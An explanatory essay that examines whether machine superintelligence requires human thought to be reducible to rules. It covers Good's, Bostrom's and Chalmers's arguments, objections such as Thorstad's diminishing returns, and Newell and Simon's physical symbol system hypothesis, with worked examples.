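# Does machine superintelligence require that human thought be reducible to discrete processes and rules?

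## What is claimed, and four things "reducible to rules" can mean

Superintelligence usually means a machine that greatly outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Mathematicians, philosophers and AI researchers have discussed the prospect since the 1960s. Critics have objected for about as long that the discussion falsely assumes thinking consists of small separate steps that follow fixed rules. They argue that if thinking is nothing like that, no one can program it into a computer, let alone program something better.

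In the summer of 1956, ten scientists met at Dartmouth College for the workshop that many people count as the start of AI as a field. The picture that critics describe was already in the proposal that won the workshop its funding, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom quotes in *Superintelligence* (2014). The scientists planned to work on the conjecture that people could, in principle, describe learning and everything else that makes up intelligence exactly enough to build a machine that simulates it. This conjecture combines two ideas, that somebody can describe thinking exactly and that a machine can imitate it. One could be true without the other, and the same goes for several other things people mean when they call thought "reducible to rules".

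### Superintelligence as a claim about performance

The best-known early definition comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defined such a machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so the machine could design a better one, which could do the same. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

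Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined superintelligence as a single intellect that far outdoes even the most gifted people at almost everything, from original scientific work to sound judgement and dealing with others. This excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things no individual can, but they are not single intellects, and they are very bad at some tasks. For example, nobody can hold a conversation with the scientific community. Bostrom's 2014 book defined superintelligence in terms of cognitive performance that greatly exceeds that of humans in virtually all domains of interest.

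Good and Bostrom both defined the machine by what it can do, which leaves open how it works. Bostrom made this explicit in 1998, writing that it could be a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue, and that it might or might not be conscious. Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would most likely contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", which is quite different from a clerk following a rulebook.

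In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) stipulates that, for the purposes of his argument, intelligence is a matter of the outputs a system produces and is disposed to produce. On his scale, AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++, or superintelligence, is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He focuses on outputs because machines with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they had anything that deserves to be called understanding. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, likewise treat intelligence and consciousness as independent in principle, although they think many of the features that point to one are also useful for the other.

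Chalmers admits that the scale assumes there is such a thing as intelligence and that it can be compared between very different systems. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, reject the single scale. They expect machines to combine superhuman abilities in some domains with subhuman ones in others, in patterns unlike any person's. This is less of a problem for a definition by tasks, which only requires a comparison on each task. But that definition is very demanding. A machine could surpass everyone at mathematics, medicine and law and still fall short of "nearly all" tasks because it failed at a fair number of things any adult can do.

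### Algorithms, Turing machines and the Church-Turing thesis

An algorithm is a finite list of exact steps that someone can carry out without judgement. Logicians also call it an "effective method" or a "mechanical procedure". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), the philosopher Jack Copeland gives four conditions that such a method must meet. The instructions are exact and finite in number. They produce the result in finitely many steps if carried out without error. A human being could, at least in principle, carry them out with only paper and pencil. Carrying them out takes no insight, intuition or ingenuity.

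Long addition meets all four. To add 478 and 256:

1. Write one number under the other, with the right-hand digits in line, and begin at the right-hand column.
2. Add the two digits in the column, plus 1 if there is a carry.
3. Write down the last digit of the result. If the result is 10 or more, carry 1.
4. Move one column to the left and go back to step 2. If no columns are left, write down any remaining carry and stop.

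The first column adds up to 14, so you write 4 and carry 1. The next is 7 + 5 + 1 = 13, so you write 3 and carry 1. The last is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, so the answer is 734. A child who has memorized the single-digit sums can do this without knowing what a number is.

In 1936 Turing described this kind of work mathematically. A "computer" was then a person employed to calculate by rote, and Turing asked what such a person strictly needs. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* gives his answers. A paper tape divided into squares can replace the sheet. The person can distinguish only finitely many symbols, changes one square at a time, and passes through only finitely many relevant states of mind. A Turing machine replaces the person with a device that reads and writes one square of the tape at a time. The device has a finite number of internal states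 and a table that fixes, for each combination of state and symbol, what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next.

The addition procedure needs only a small table. Each square holds one whole column of the sum, so "8 above 6" counts as a single symbol, and there are 100 of these plus the blank. The machine has two working states, "carry" and "no carry", which do the job of the child's memory of the carried 1. It starts at the right-hand end in "no carry", reads "8 above 6", writes 4, enters "carry" and moves left. Two states and 101 symbols make 202 lines of table, which are enough to add numbers of any length.

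Turing also described a universal machine, which reads a description of any other Turing machine from its tape and then does whatever that machine would do. Today's general-purpose computers work on the same principle, with one device running a different stored program for each job.

The Church-Turing thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, is the claim that a Turing machine can compute every function whose values a person could obtain by an effective method. The notion of an effective method is informal, because it depends on what counts as "no insight", so the case for the thesis has rested largely on accumulated evidence, which is strong. Church started from quite different definitions, which turned out to cover exactly the same functions as Turing's, as have all the later attempts that Copeland surveys. The thesis does not imply that Turing machines can compute everything,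 and Turing proved that they cannot. One reason is that there are more real numbers than programs.

The Church-Turing thesis is a conditional: if there is an effective method for a task, a Turing machine can do the task. It is not about brains or any other physical system. To draw a conclusion about the mind from it, one has to add the premise that thinking is an effective method, which is the point in dispute. Whether a Turing machine can compute what every physical system does is a separate question, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes some of the claims now made under the thesis's name as very distant relatives of the original.

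Copeland calls the inference from the Church-Turing thesis to a computational mind "the Church-Turing fallacy", and even people who know better can end up with it in print. In *Did I Commit the Church-Turing Fallacy?*, a philosopher recalls opening a new encyclopedia in 2006 and being astonished to find the fallacy in their own entry on artificial intelligence. According to the entry, if the Church-Turing thesis is correct, stored-program computers can perform any computation and "can reproduce mental processes". Pigliucci (2013) complains of the same inference among defenders of a computational theory of mind, some of whom write as though mathematicians had proved the theory. The theory may be true, but the mathematics of 1936 does not show it.

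### The four theses

With these terms in hand, "thought is reducible to rules" splits into at least four claims. From the strongest to the weakest:

- **Rule thesis:** human thought consists of operations on discrete symbols under rules that someone could write down.
- **Computation thesis:** human thought is computation of some kind, perhaps without any rules about its subject matter that anyone could state.
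- **Simulation thesis:** a computer could reproduce what a brain does closely enough to behave as intelligently, whatever the brain itself is doing.
- **Performance thesis:** people can build some machine that outperforms the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, by whatever means.

The rule thesis is the one most critics have in mind. It holds that thinking is like long addition, with symbols for chairs, debts and diseases in place of digits. The expert systems of the 1980s worked this way. Programmers questioned specialists, wrote their knowledge down as facts and rules in a formal language, and had the program draw simple inferences. The physical symbol system hypothesis of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI, is a related claim.

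Müller (2009), in *Symbol Grounding in Computational Systems*, borrows Wittgenstein's distinction between following a rule, which requires understanding it, and merely acting in accordance with one. On Müller's account, a computer only acts in accordance with rules, as a vending machine does when it takes coins and drops a can. So people's unawareness of consulting any rules does not refute the rule thesis, because the thesis does not require awareness. The fact that neurons obey the laws of physics does not establish the thesis either, since planets also obey those laws and no one thinks they manipulate symbols.

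The computation thesis and the rule thesis differ in what the rules are about. In long addition, the rules are about digits, which stand for the numbers being added. In a neural network (a program of many weighted connections whose weights come from training), the exact steps are multiplications and additions of weights. Bostrom describes a network that learned from sonar signals to tell submarines, mines and sea life apart more accurately than human experts could, although nobody had worked out beforehand how to define the categories. The whole program is an algorithm, but its author wrote no rule about submarines, and there may be no tidy one to extract from the trained network. If brains work in a similar way, the computation thesis is true and the rule thesis is false.

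One difficulty for the computation thesis is saying when an object computes. Copeland (1996), in *What is computation?*, says that an organ computes if it stands in a modelling relationship "of a certain kind" to the specification of an algorithm, and he takes the hard part to be specifying that kind. If any mapping counts, a bucket of water computes too, and the thesis is true but trivial.

The simulation thesis is about what a computer can reproduce, not about what thought is. Its most discussed form is brain emulation, which Chalmers describes as simulating the brain's internal processes in enough detail to replicate approximate patterns of behaviour. Under the performance thesis, the machine doesn't have to simulate a brain and can work in any way, including one unlike anything in nature.

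### How far each thesis implies the next

The implications mostly hold going down the list. Operations on symbols under exact rules are computation by definition, so the rule thesis implies the computation thesis. The computation thesis implies the simulation thesis because, if thought is computation, a universal machine (a general-purpose computer with enough memory and time) can carry out the same computation. This second implication assumes "computation" means what Turing meant by it. A few theorists have described machines that would compute more than any Turing machine can, and if the brain were one of those, the implication would fail.

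The last step is weaker than it looks, because even if a computer could match a human brain, it would not follow that people could build one at a price anyone would pay, or improve it until it greatly outperformed people. For this reason, Chalmers uses separate premises to argue for the move beyond human level. Of the four theses, the performance thesis assumes the least about minds, but it also includes a claim about engineering that the others lack.

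Going up the list, nothing follows at all. A chess program, a weather simulation and an aeroplane show why.

Bostrom recounts that in the late 1950s several experts thought whoever built a successful chess machine would have reached the core of human intellectual endeavour. They were drawing a conclusion about the mind from performance. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by using a special-purpose algorithm and fast processors to search millions of positions a second, which no human player does. It could only play chess, and its victory did not explain to psychologists how Kasparov thought. Deep Blue ran entirely on written rules, but that is not evidence for the rule thesis, which is a claim about people.

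The simulation thesis does not imply the computation thesis, because a computer could faithfully simulate a brain even if brains do not compute. Müller's example is a hurricane, which does not become a computational system when a computer models it. A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes, gives each box a temperature, a pressure and a wind, and repeatedly calculates their values a few minutes later. The results can be accurate enough to justify evacuating a city, even if the storm does not compute. Müller adds two qualifications. A hurricane does not move in discrete states, so a digital model of it may never be strictly exact, but the simulation thesis requires only that the model match "closely enough". Minds might also be a special case, where modelling one well enough creates one. Even that would show only that running the right program is sufficient for a mind, and brains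 might still produce minds in some other way.

An airliner flies faster than any bird and carries several hundred people across an ocean, and its designers did not need to reproduce feathers, flapping or a bird's brain. Aeroplanes beat birds at speed, range and load, which are the parts of flying that people wanted, but they remain much worse at the rest, such as landing on a twig or catching food in mid-air. Deep Blue's abilities were narrower still. The two cases prove that a machine can outperform something without copying it, but they do not show that anyone can build a machine that outperforms humans at "nearly all cognitive tasks" that way. A machine with the mixed abilities that Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect would be rather like the aeroplane.

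Refuting the computation thesis also refutes the rule thesis, because the rule thesis implies it. The simulation and performance theses are unaffected, and a defender of superintelligence may be content with those. To show that superintelligence is impossible, a critic has to refute the performance thesis directly, or refute one of the other theses and show that the performance thesis depends on it.

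A claim about superintelligence could need one of these four theses in two senses. The thesis might be part of what the claim says, so that the claim could not be true if the thesis were false. Or the thesis might support the claim, so that without it nobody would have good reason to believe the claim, even if it were true. Good's and Bostrom's definitions mention no theory of the mind, which bears on the first sense. They cannot settle the second, because we can define a machine perfectly well without having any reason to expect that anyone will ever build it.

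## The arguments that superintelligence is possible, premise by premise

Good defined the ultraintelligent machine and argued that it would start an intelligence explosion, in which each machine designs a better one and machines become far more intelligent than people. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, he wrote, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

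The explosion needs a first machine to start it. Most of Good's paper is about how people might design one, including how a neural network could store meanings and learn from experience, but he called this speculative and offered no blueprint. Someone had objected on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good guessed in reply that if people could build such a machine at all, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the cost.

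In 2010 Chalmers broke the reasoning into premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false. On his scale of AI, AI+ and AI++, the argument runs:

1. There will be AI, at human level or above.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, beyond the most intelligent human.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, or superintelligence.
4. So there will be AI++.

Chalmers allows centuries for the first premise and decades for each of the next two, and he adds "absent defeaters" to every line of the argument. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a shortage of energy, a ban or a lack of interest. He thinks the most likely defeater is that people, or the machines themselves, won't want to continue. His conclusion is therefore mainly about what people and their machines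 can do, which brings it close to the performance thesis.

### Human-level AI by copying the brain

Chalmers has two arguments for the first premise. One is about brain emulation:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

A "machine" here is a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact in lawful ways. Every other organ of the body seems to be a machine in this sense, and Chalmers sees no reason to make an exception for the brain. One can accept step 1 without believing that the brain computes anything. Step 2 rests mainly on the claim that a computer can simulate microphysical processes as closely as anyone likes. Step 3 is nearly true by definition, because an emulation approximately reproduces a person's patterns of behaviour and Chalmers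 measures intelligence by behaviour.

The argument does not require anyone to understand thinking. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander objected that we would need complete knowledge of our own minds to design something more intelligent than ourselves. Chalmers replied in 2012 that people could copy a brain by brute force and work out the theory afterwards, once they had an emulation to experiment on.

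In *Introduction*, which opens a journal symposium on the argument, Awret (2012) sorts the critics by the step they reject. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield rejects steps 1 and 2 because she holds that the brain is non-computational. Step 1 doesn't mention computation, so this is a poor reason to reject it, but it may be a good reason to reject step 2. The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky attacks step 2 directly, denying that anyone can simulate microphysical processes arbitrarily closely.

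Greenfield and two other contributors also objected that intelligence involves more than processing information, and that it needs understanding, a body or a culture. Chalmers answers that engineers can give an AI a robot body, or simulate the surroundings along with the brain. He also says the argument still works if "understanding" replaces "intelligence" throughout. I think step 3 would then need a separate defence, because matching a person's behaviour would no longer be enough by definition.

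The emulation argument depends on the simulation thesis and a claim about what engineers will be able to do within centuries. It doesn't depend on the rule thesis or the computation thesis. A computer might simulate a brain that does not itself compute, just as it simulates a hurricane.

### Human-level AI because evolution managed it

The other argument for the first premise is shorter:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence, mechanically and without miracles.
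2. If evolution did that, people can produce AI before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Evolution has no foresight and people have some, so people should be much faster at producing intelligence. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, had already used evolution to guess which part of building an intelligent machine is hard. A baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, but its ancestors were human for only about a million, so the main problem should be to build something with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Going from the lizard to a baby would cost many times more, and from there to the baby Newton only a small percentage extra.

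Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, found a gap in step 2. Suppose evolution produces human-level intelligence on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life. Everyone who wonders about the odds would still live on a planet where it happened, so the fact that intelligence evolved on Earth does not, by itself, show that it evolves easily.

How serious this is depends on an unsettled dispute about what people may infer from their own existence. According to the "self-indication assumption", our existence is evidence for hypotheses that imply many observers, and there would be far more observers if intelligence evolved easily. Those who reject this assumption have to look at the evolutionary record, including animals such as the octopus, which evolved intelligence separately from our ancestors. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the record rules out many, though not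 all, of the ways intelligence could have been hard to evolve. They think the argument should still raise our confidence somewhat.

Even if intelligence was easy for evolution to produce, replaying evolution on a computer would take a great deal of computation. Shulman and Bostrom put the number of neurons in the world's animals at about 10²⁵. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations for each second of simulated time. Simulating a billion years of evolution in one year would therefore take 10²⁵ × 10³ × 10⁹ = 10³⁷ operations a second. With cruder or finer models, their estimates range from 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴. The fastest supercomputer at the time performed 10¹⁶, and they judged that even a century of hardware growth at the usual rate would not close the gap. Engineers could skip much of what evolution did, such as inventing the chemistry of cells and running arms races between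 parasites and immune systems, but Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether that would reduce the computation by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude.

People could quite plausibly find a much shorter route than evolution did, but as Shulman and Bostrom point out, evidence for this must come from outside the evolutionary argument. Chalmers later made that argument secondary, behind the one from emulation.

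The evolutionary argument doesn't depend on how brains work, so it can support the performance thesis directly, without the rule, computation or simulation theses. The exception is the plan to replay evolution in software. It succeeds only if a program can behave as intelligently as a person, which is most of the simulation thesis.

Besides emulation and artificial evolution, Chalmers lists machine learning and direct programming as possible routes to AI. In direct programming, people write the whole program themselves, perhaps with a database of knowledge about the world. This is the only route that resembles the rule thesis, and it is the one he doubted would succeed. Even this route would require only that rules be enough for the machine, not that people think by rules. Good had similarly favored neural networks over machines built around a formal language in 1965. Designers of a formal-language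 machine would need to solve every problem about meaning first, whereas a neural network might learn meanings as a child does, through reward and correction.

### Does the AI have to be a computer?

The philosophers J. R. Lucas and Hubert Dreyfus and the mathematician Roger Penrose have argued, for different reasons, that no computer can do what a human mind does. Chalmers thinks their arguments fail, but his main reply is that the case for superintelligence doesn't require the AI to be a classical computer, or even a computational system. Dreyfus denies that the brain follows rules for manipulating symbols, but allows that it may work by lower-level processes like those in a neural network. Penrose thinks the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, but he takes these to be physical. If either is right, engineers could try to build an artificial system that uses the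 same processes.

The reply works well against Dreyfus, because people already build neural networks. Against Penrose, it depends on whether anyone could build the machine. Penrose (1990) agrees that a properly intelligent device would have to harness the nonalgorithmic physics that he believes underlies conscious thought. He expects to find this physics in the gap between quantum theory and the classical physics of everyday objects. But he says that at present "we totally lack the physical understanding" to construct such a device, even in principle. He gave much the same answer five years later, when Patel interviewed him for *The ascendancy of man* (1995), saying that a genuinely intelligent non-human device is possible, but that nobody knows how to make one and computing is not the way to do it.

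So Penrose accepts the possibility that Chalmers is defending. But Chalmers's premise is that people will have AI within centuries, and his main reason was that computers can simulate microphysical processes as closely as anyone likes, which Penrose denies. Without that reason, one has to hope that physicists will discover the missing process and that engineers will then learn to control it. That hope is not foolish over several centuries, but there is much less evidence for it than for the original premise.

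Chalmers could point out that people often use processes they don't understand. Brewers relied on yeast for thousands of years before anyone knew what it was. Bostrom listed cultured brain tissue as one thing a superintelligence might be made of, and a device grown from living neurons would use whatever physics neurons use, whether or not anyone understood it. I think this is the best answer to the objection that no one knows how. But engineers could not easily redesign living neurons, and they would have to do so to get beyond human level.

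In a similar reply to the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord, Chalmers suggests that even an ordinary computer might build a non-computational machine if it could manipulate the right natural processes. This reply also works only if someone or something can find those processes.

The simulation thesis is part of the evidence that superintelligence is possible, though the claim itself does not include it. If the thesis is false, superintelligence may still be possible, but the emulation argument gives little reason to expect it.

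Even if engineers can harness any physical process, someone could still object that the brain is not a mechanical system. Chalmers associates this view with a strong form of Cartesian dualism, in which nonphysical aspects of the mind affect what the brain does. People might be able to emulate or create such processes artificially, but he admits that this isn't obvious, and if they can't, human-level AI may be impossible. He has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness but sees little evidence for this version of it, though he doesn't consider the matter entirely settled.

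### From human level to beyond the best human

The second premise starts from AI and ends at AI+. Chalmers argues for it as follows:

1. If there is AI, people will have produced it by an extendible method.
2. If the method is extendible, they will soon be able to extend it.
3. Extending it will yield AI+.
4. So, absent defeaters, if there is AI, there will soon be AI+.

An extendible method is one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Steps 2 and 3 follow from this definition, so the argument depends on step 1. Biological reproduction, the standard way of producing human-level intelligence, is not extendible because, as Chalmers notes, better sex does not produce more intelligent babies.

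Brain emulation has the same defect. Suppose engineers emulate an ordinary accountant, coarsely at first, and add detail until the emulation behaves exactly like the accountant. It then can't be improved any further as an emulation, and it is no better at physics than the accountant was. Emulation might still help people find another method. They could run the copy on faster hardware, run many copies together, alter the copies, or study them to learn how brains work. But each of these adds something to emulation, so the best argument for the first premise does not also support the second.

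Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution look more promising. People improve almost every program they write, and they can give a learning system a better algorithm or more training. Chalmers thinks that if AI is possible, learning or evolution should be able to produce it. He also thinks a method such as emulation would at least speed up the search for an extendible method.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit. Chalmers answered that the second premise needs only a small, finite extension. This seems right, because the extension has to cover just the difference between an average person and the most intelligent one, and both have much the same kind of brain.

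A better objection is that humans are already at or near the limit of intelligence, or that the ability to create intelligence stops at exactly the human level. Chalmers finds neither idea very plausible, though he can't exclude them. Good considered the first in a footnote, wondering whether a brain above a certain size might become unmanageable, like an overgrown business. He preferred a more ordinary explanation of why people aren't more intelligent, which doesn't apply to machines: neurons may be as small as they can get without too much noise, and heads as large as they can get without making people top-heavy.

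None of this involves the rule, computation or simulation thesis. The second premise is about engineering and belongs to the part of the performance thesis that concerns what people can build.

### Proportionality and the intelligence explosion

Chalmers bases the third premise on Good's reasoning. The first AI+, AI₁, is more intelligent than its creator, AI₀, by some amount δ. If each machine creates a successor more intelligent than itself by at least δ, and the series goes on long enough, one of its members will be AI++.

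The hard part is the claim that each machine can do this. It depends on what he calls a "proportionality thesis", according to which an increase in intelligence always brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. For example, if AI++ means a hundred times human intelligence and every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the series passes that level at the 49th generation, since 1.1⁴⁹ is about 107.

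Suppose the gains shrink, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. Starting from 1, the machines reach 1.10, then 1.155, then about 1.18, and they never get past about 1.21, no matter how many generations follow. Each machine is more intelligent than its creator, as Good expected, but there is no explosion. Chalmers himself gives this case as a way the thesis might fail. The thesis might also fail because intelligence has an upper limit, or because more intelligent systems aren't always better designers.

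He replies that it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to the highest possible intelligence. He adds that small differences between designers can lead to large differences in what they design. His example is that Turing designed a computer, while an average person designed nothing important.

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single observation from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also objects that intelligence is different from the ability to design computers, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but much worse at designing them. Both objections seem correct to me.

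Thorstad also argues that returns usually diminish, because the best ideas tend to come first. Between 1971 and 2014, chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, but their research became eighteen times less productive, and they made up for it with far more people and money. Bottlenecks also limit progress. If designers can speed up nine-tenths of the work in an algorithm but not the last tenth, the algorithm will never run more than ten times as fast.

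Thorstad's evidence that performance grows slowly is harder to interpret. In chess, Go, weather prediction and other fields, exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains. But the gains in chess and Go were in Elo rating, where every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds by about ten, so a linear gain in rating is an exponential gain in the odds. Chalmers concedes that the argument for an explosion depends on the scale, and that for any scale on which it succeeds there is almost certainly another on which it fails. We therefore have to ask whether the resulting machines would count as far more intelligent in the ordinary sense.

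Diminishing returns are a stronger objection to an intelligence explosion than to superintelligence itself. Thorstad argues against growth through many orders of magnitude, and grants that declining productivity may not seriously threaten research that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. A machine could greatly outperform the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks without surpassing them by as much as they surpass a mouse. People might also reach superintelligence slowly, with more researchers and more hardware at each step. Chalmers adds that speed could make up for a good deal. A machine that did in one second what the Manhattan Project did in five years would be far beyond us even if its thoughts were no deeper than the physicists'.

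The argument also has a parody, which Chalmers heard from a teacher in an audience at Berkeley. A superteacher surpasses all existing teachers at teaching. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better ones, and there would be a "teaching explosion". Nobody expects this. One likely reason is that pupils' brains set a limit that better teaching can't raise, while a designer of machines can change the hardware as well as the training. This difference is real, but it is a fact about hardware that has to be checked. Good's reasoning is the same in both cases, so we can't use it to decide which explosion to expect. Chalmers has said that he has no knockdown argument here, and that the prospects for an explosion may depend largely on proportionality.

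The third premise supports the part of the performance thesis that depends on the word "greatly" in the definition of superintelligence. It is not about how humans think, so refuting the rule thesis or the computation thesis would not refute it.

### The argument without "intelligence"

Some people doubt that intelligence is a single thing that these machines could have more of. To address this doubt, Chalmers restates the argument with two capacities, G and H. G has to be self-amplifying, meaning that people can create a system with more G than they have, and that a system's ability to create systems with G rises at least in proportion to its own G. If people can create a system with δ times their own G, where δ is now a ratio greater than 1, that system can create one with at least δ times its own G. After n generations, G is at least δⁿ times the human level.

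H is any capacity people care about. The argument requires only that a large enough increase in G eventually brings any given increase in H. For example, G might be skill at programming and H a particular kind of reasoning. If better programmers can write programs that are even better at programming, and the reasoning improves along with the programming, both will explode.

This version doesn't need a single scale of intelligence, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject. It also avoids confusing intelligence with design ability, because G can simply be design ability. But it weakens the Turing example further. Thorstad notes that Turing's machines had no obvious ability to design anything, so they can't show that design ability amplifies itself.

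The restatement also raises the question of how many capacities are linked to G. Chalmers calls this an open question. He finds a link more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy, although a good enough designer might be able to create happy systems without being happy. If superintelligence means outperforming the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, the link has to hold for nearly all of those tasks. If it holds for programming and mathematics but not for judging character or settling a quarrel, the explosion will produce a machine that is extremely good at the first two but possibly no better than an ordinary person at the others.

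## The physical symbol system hypothesis

Chalmers doubted that anyone would reach human-level AI by writing the whole program directly. Many of the field's founders expected to do so, and their explanation of why it should work was close to the rule thesis.

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955) states the Dartmouth conjecture, that people can describe "every aspect of learning" and every other feature of intelligence exactly enough for a machine to simulate it. The conjecture could be true even if the rule thesis is false, because a programmer can describe exactly how a neural network changes its weights after each mistake and still have no idea how to describe what the network has learned.

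In the Dartmouth proposal, McCarthy and colleagues offered only as a speculation the idea that people do much of their thinking by handling words under rules. They admitted that nobody had formulated this idea very precisely or worked out examples. The next item on their agenda was "neuron nets", and Minsky had already built a machine that simulated learning in them.

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon later formulated the general idea precisely in their 1975 Turing Award lecture. They had been writing problem-solving programs since the mid-1950s.

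### Symbols, expressions and processes

In that lecture, published as *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1976), Newell and Simon defined a physical symbol system as a machine that produces a changing collection of symbol structures, called expressions. Symbols are physical patterns, and an expression consists of symbols that are physically related, for example by being next to each other. The machine has processes that create, modify, copy and destroy expressions. It exists in a world that contains more than symbols.

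Two further notions, designation and interpretation, connect the symbols to that world and to the machine's own workings. An expression *designates* an object if, given the expression, the system can affect the object or behave in ways that depend on the object. The system can *interpret* an expression if the expression designates a process and the system can carry out that process. For example, a household robot might store the expression CUP ON TABLE. This expression designates the cup's position if the robot uses its camera to update the expression whenever someone moves the cup, and uses the expression to decide where to reach. FETCH CUP designates a process, and the robot interprets it by fetching the cup.

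The system must also meet five conditions of completeness and closure:

1. A symbol can designate any expression whatsoever. Nothing about the symbol itself limits what it can stand for.
2. For every process the machine can carry out, there is an expression that designates it.
3. There are processes for creating any expression and for modifying any expression in any way.
4. Expressions are stable, so they last until the system changes or deletes them.
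5. The number of expressions the system can hold is essentially unlimited.

Newell and Simon said the physical symbol system was nothing new to computer scientists, since it closely resembles any general-purpose computer. They thought earlier theories lacked designation, in which a symbol gives a program access to something else. The marks on a Turing machine's tape are just marks. In the list-processing languages that appeared in 1956, an item in a list could be the address of another list, which let a program reach that list. Colleagues kept asking which list held the actual data, and found it strange that there were only symbols designating further structures.

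### What "necessary" and "sufficient" mean

According to Newell and Simon's hypothesis, the means that a physical symbol system has are both necessary and sufficient for "general intelligent action". By "sufficient", they meant that any large enough physical symbol system can be organized to show general intelligence. By "necessary", they meant that any system with general intelligence will turn out, on analysis, to be a physical symbol system. By "general intelligent action", they meant action with the same scope as human action, where the system can behave in any real situation in a way that serves its ends and adapts to the demands of the environment, within some limits of speed and complexity.

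The hypothesis therefore takes human intelligence as its standard. Even if the whole hypothesis is true, it shows only that what Chalmers calls AI is possible, and superintelligence needs a separate argument.

Newell and Simon insisted that the hypothesis was empirical and could be false. They compared it to the cell doctrine in biology and the germ theory of disease, short general statements that guided what scientists looked for. As they pointed out, germ theory is important even though many diseases have nothing to do with germs. The comparison is awkward because their hypothesis is about "any" intelligent system, so it can't have exceptions. A single generally intelligent system without symbols would refute the necessity half as they worded it, though it might still be sensible to look for symbols in the next system.

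### Solving a problem by search

Newell and Simon added a second hypothesis, about how symbol systems solve problems, because storing symbols does not make a machine intelligent. On their account, stating a problem means giving a test for solutions and a way to generate candidates. The system solves the problem by heuristic search, producing and modifying candidates until one passes the test, with rules of thumb to guide it towards promising ones.

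Guiding the search matters because the number of candidates grows quickly. If a chess position allows 30 moves and a program looks four moves ahead, there are 30⁴ = 810,000 lines of play. Programs of the time sometimes examined a million branches, while grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred. Newell and Simon concluded that an intelligent system is one that can avoid most of the search, and that the amount of search does not measure intelligence.

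Simon and Newell's *Human Problem Solving*, a summary of their theory as it stood in 1970, contains a good example. Each letter stands for a different digit, and D is 5:

```
  DONALD
+ GERALD
--------
  ROBERT
```

There are nine other letters and nine other digits, which gives 9! = 362,880 possible assignments. At five a minute, trying them all would take about fifty days. Many people solve the puzzle in ten minutes or less by working on whichever column the known digits constrain the most:

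1. In the right-hand column, 5 + 5 = 10, so T = 0 and there is a carry of 1.
2. In the second column from the left, O + E gives O again. This requires E plus any carry to come to 0 or 10. Since 0 is taken, E = 9, with a carry of 1 coming in and another going out.
3. In the left-hand column, 5 + G + 1 = R, so R is more than 5. In the second column from the right, L + L + 1 ends in R, so R is odd. Since 9 is taken, R = 7.
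4. In the third column from the right, A + A plus any carry ends in 9, so the carry is 1 and A = 4.
5. L + L + 1 must therefore end in 7 and produce a carry, so L = 8.
6. From the left-hand column, G = 1.
7. The letters N, B and O and the digits 2, 3 and 6 remain. N + 7 must end in B and produce a carry, so N = 6 and B = 3, which leaves O = 2.

The sum is 526,485 + 197,485 = 723,970. Every step turns one symbol structure into another by replacing a letter with a digit. Only the last three letters require trial and error, and there are six ways to assign digits to them.

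In other problems, the difference between the current state and the goal guides the program. To solve 7X + 3 = 4X + 15, a program can compare the equation with the goal form, "X = some number". The goal form has no X on the right, so the program subtracts 4X from both sides and gets 3X + 3 = 15. It then removes the unwanted 3 to get 3X = 12, and divides by 3 to get X = 4. Newell and Simon called this means-ends analysis. Their General Problem Solver, a program from about 1957, applied it to a range of tasks by repeatedly finding a difference and choosing an operation that would reduce it.

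### Evidence from programs

Newell and Simon's evidence for sufficiency was that programs of this kind worked. Their Logic Theorist could read, write, store, erase and compare patterns, and it used these abilities to prove theorems in logic. For the harder proofs it typically searched about 50 branches, whereas blind search would have had to go through a number of possibilities hundreds or thousands of digits long. Simon and Newell called the program "a demonstration of sufficiency", though it demonstrated sufficiency only for proofs in logic.

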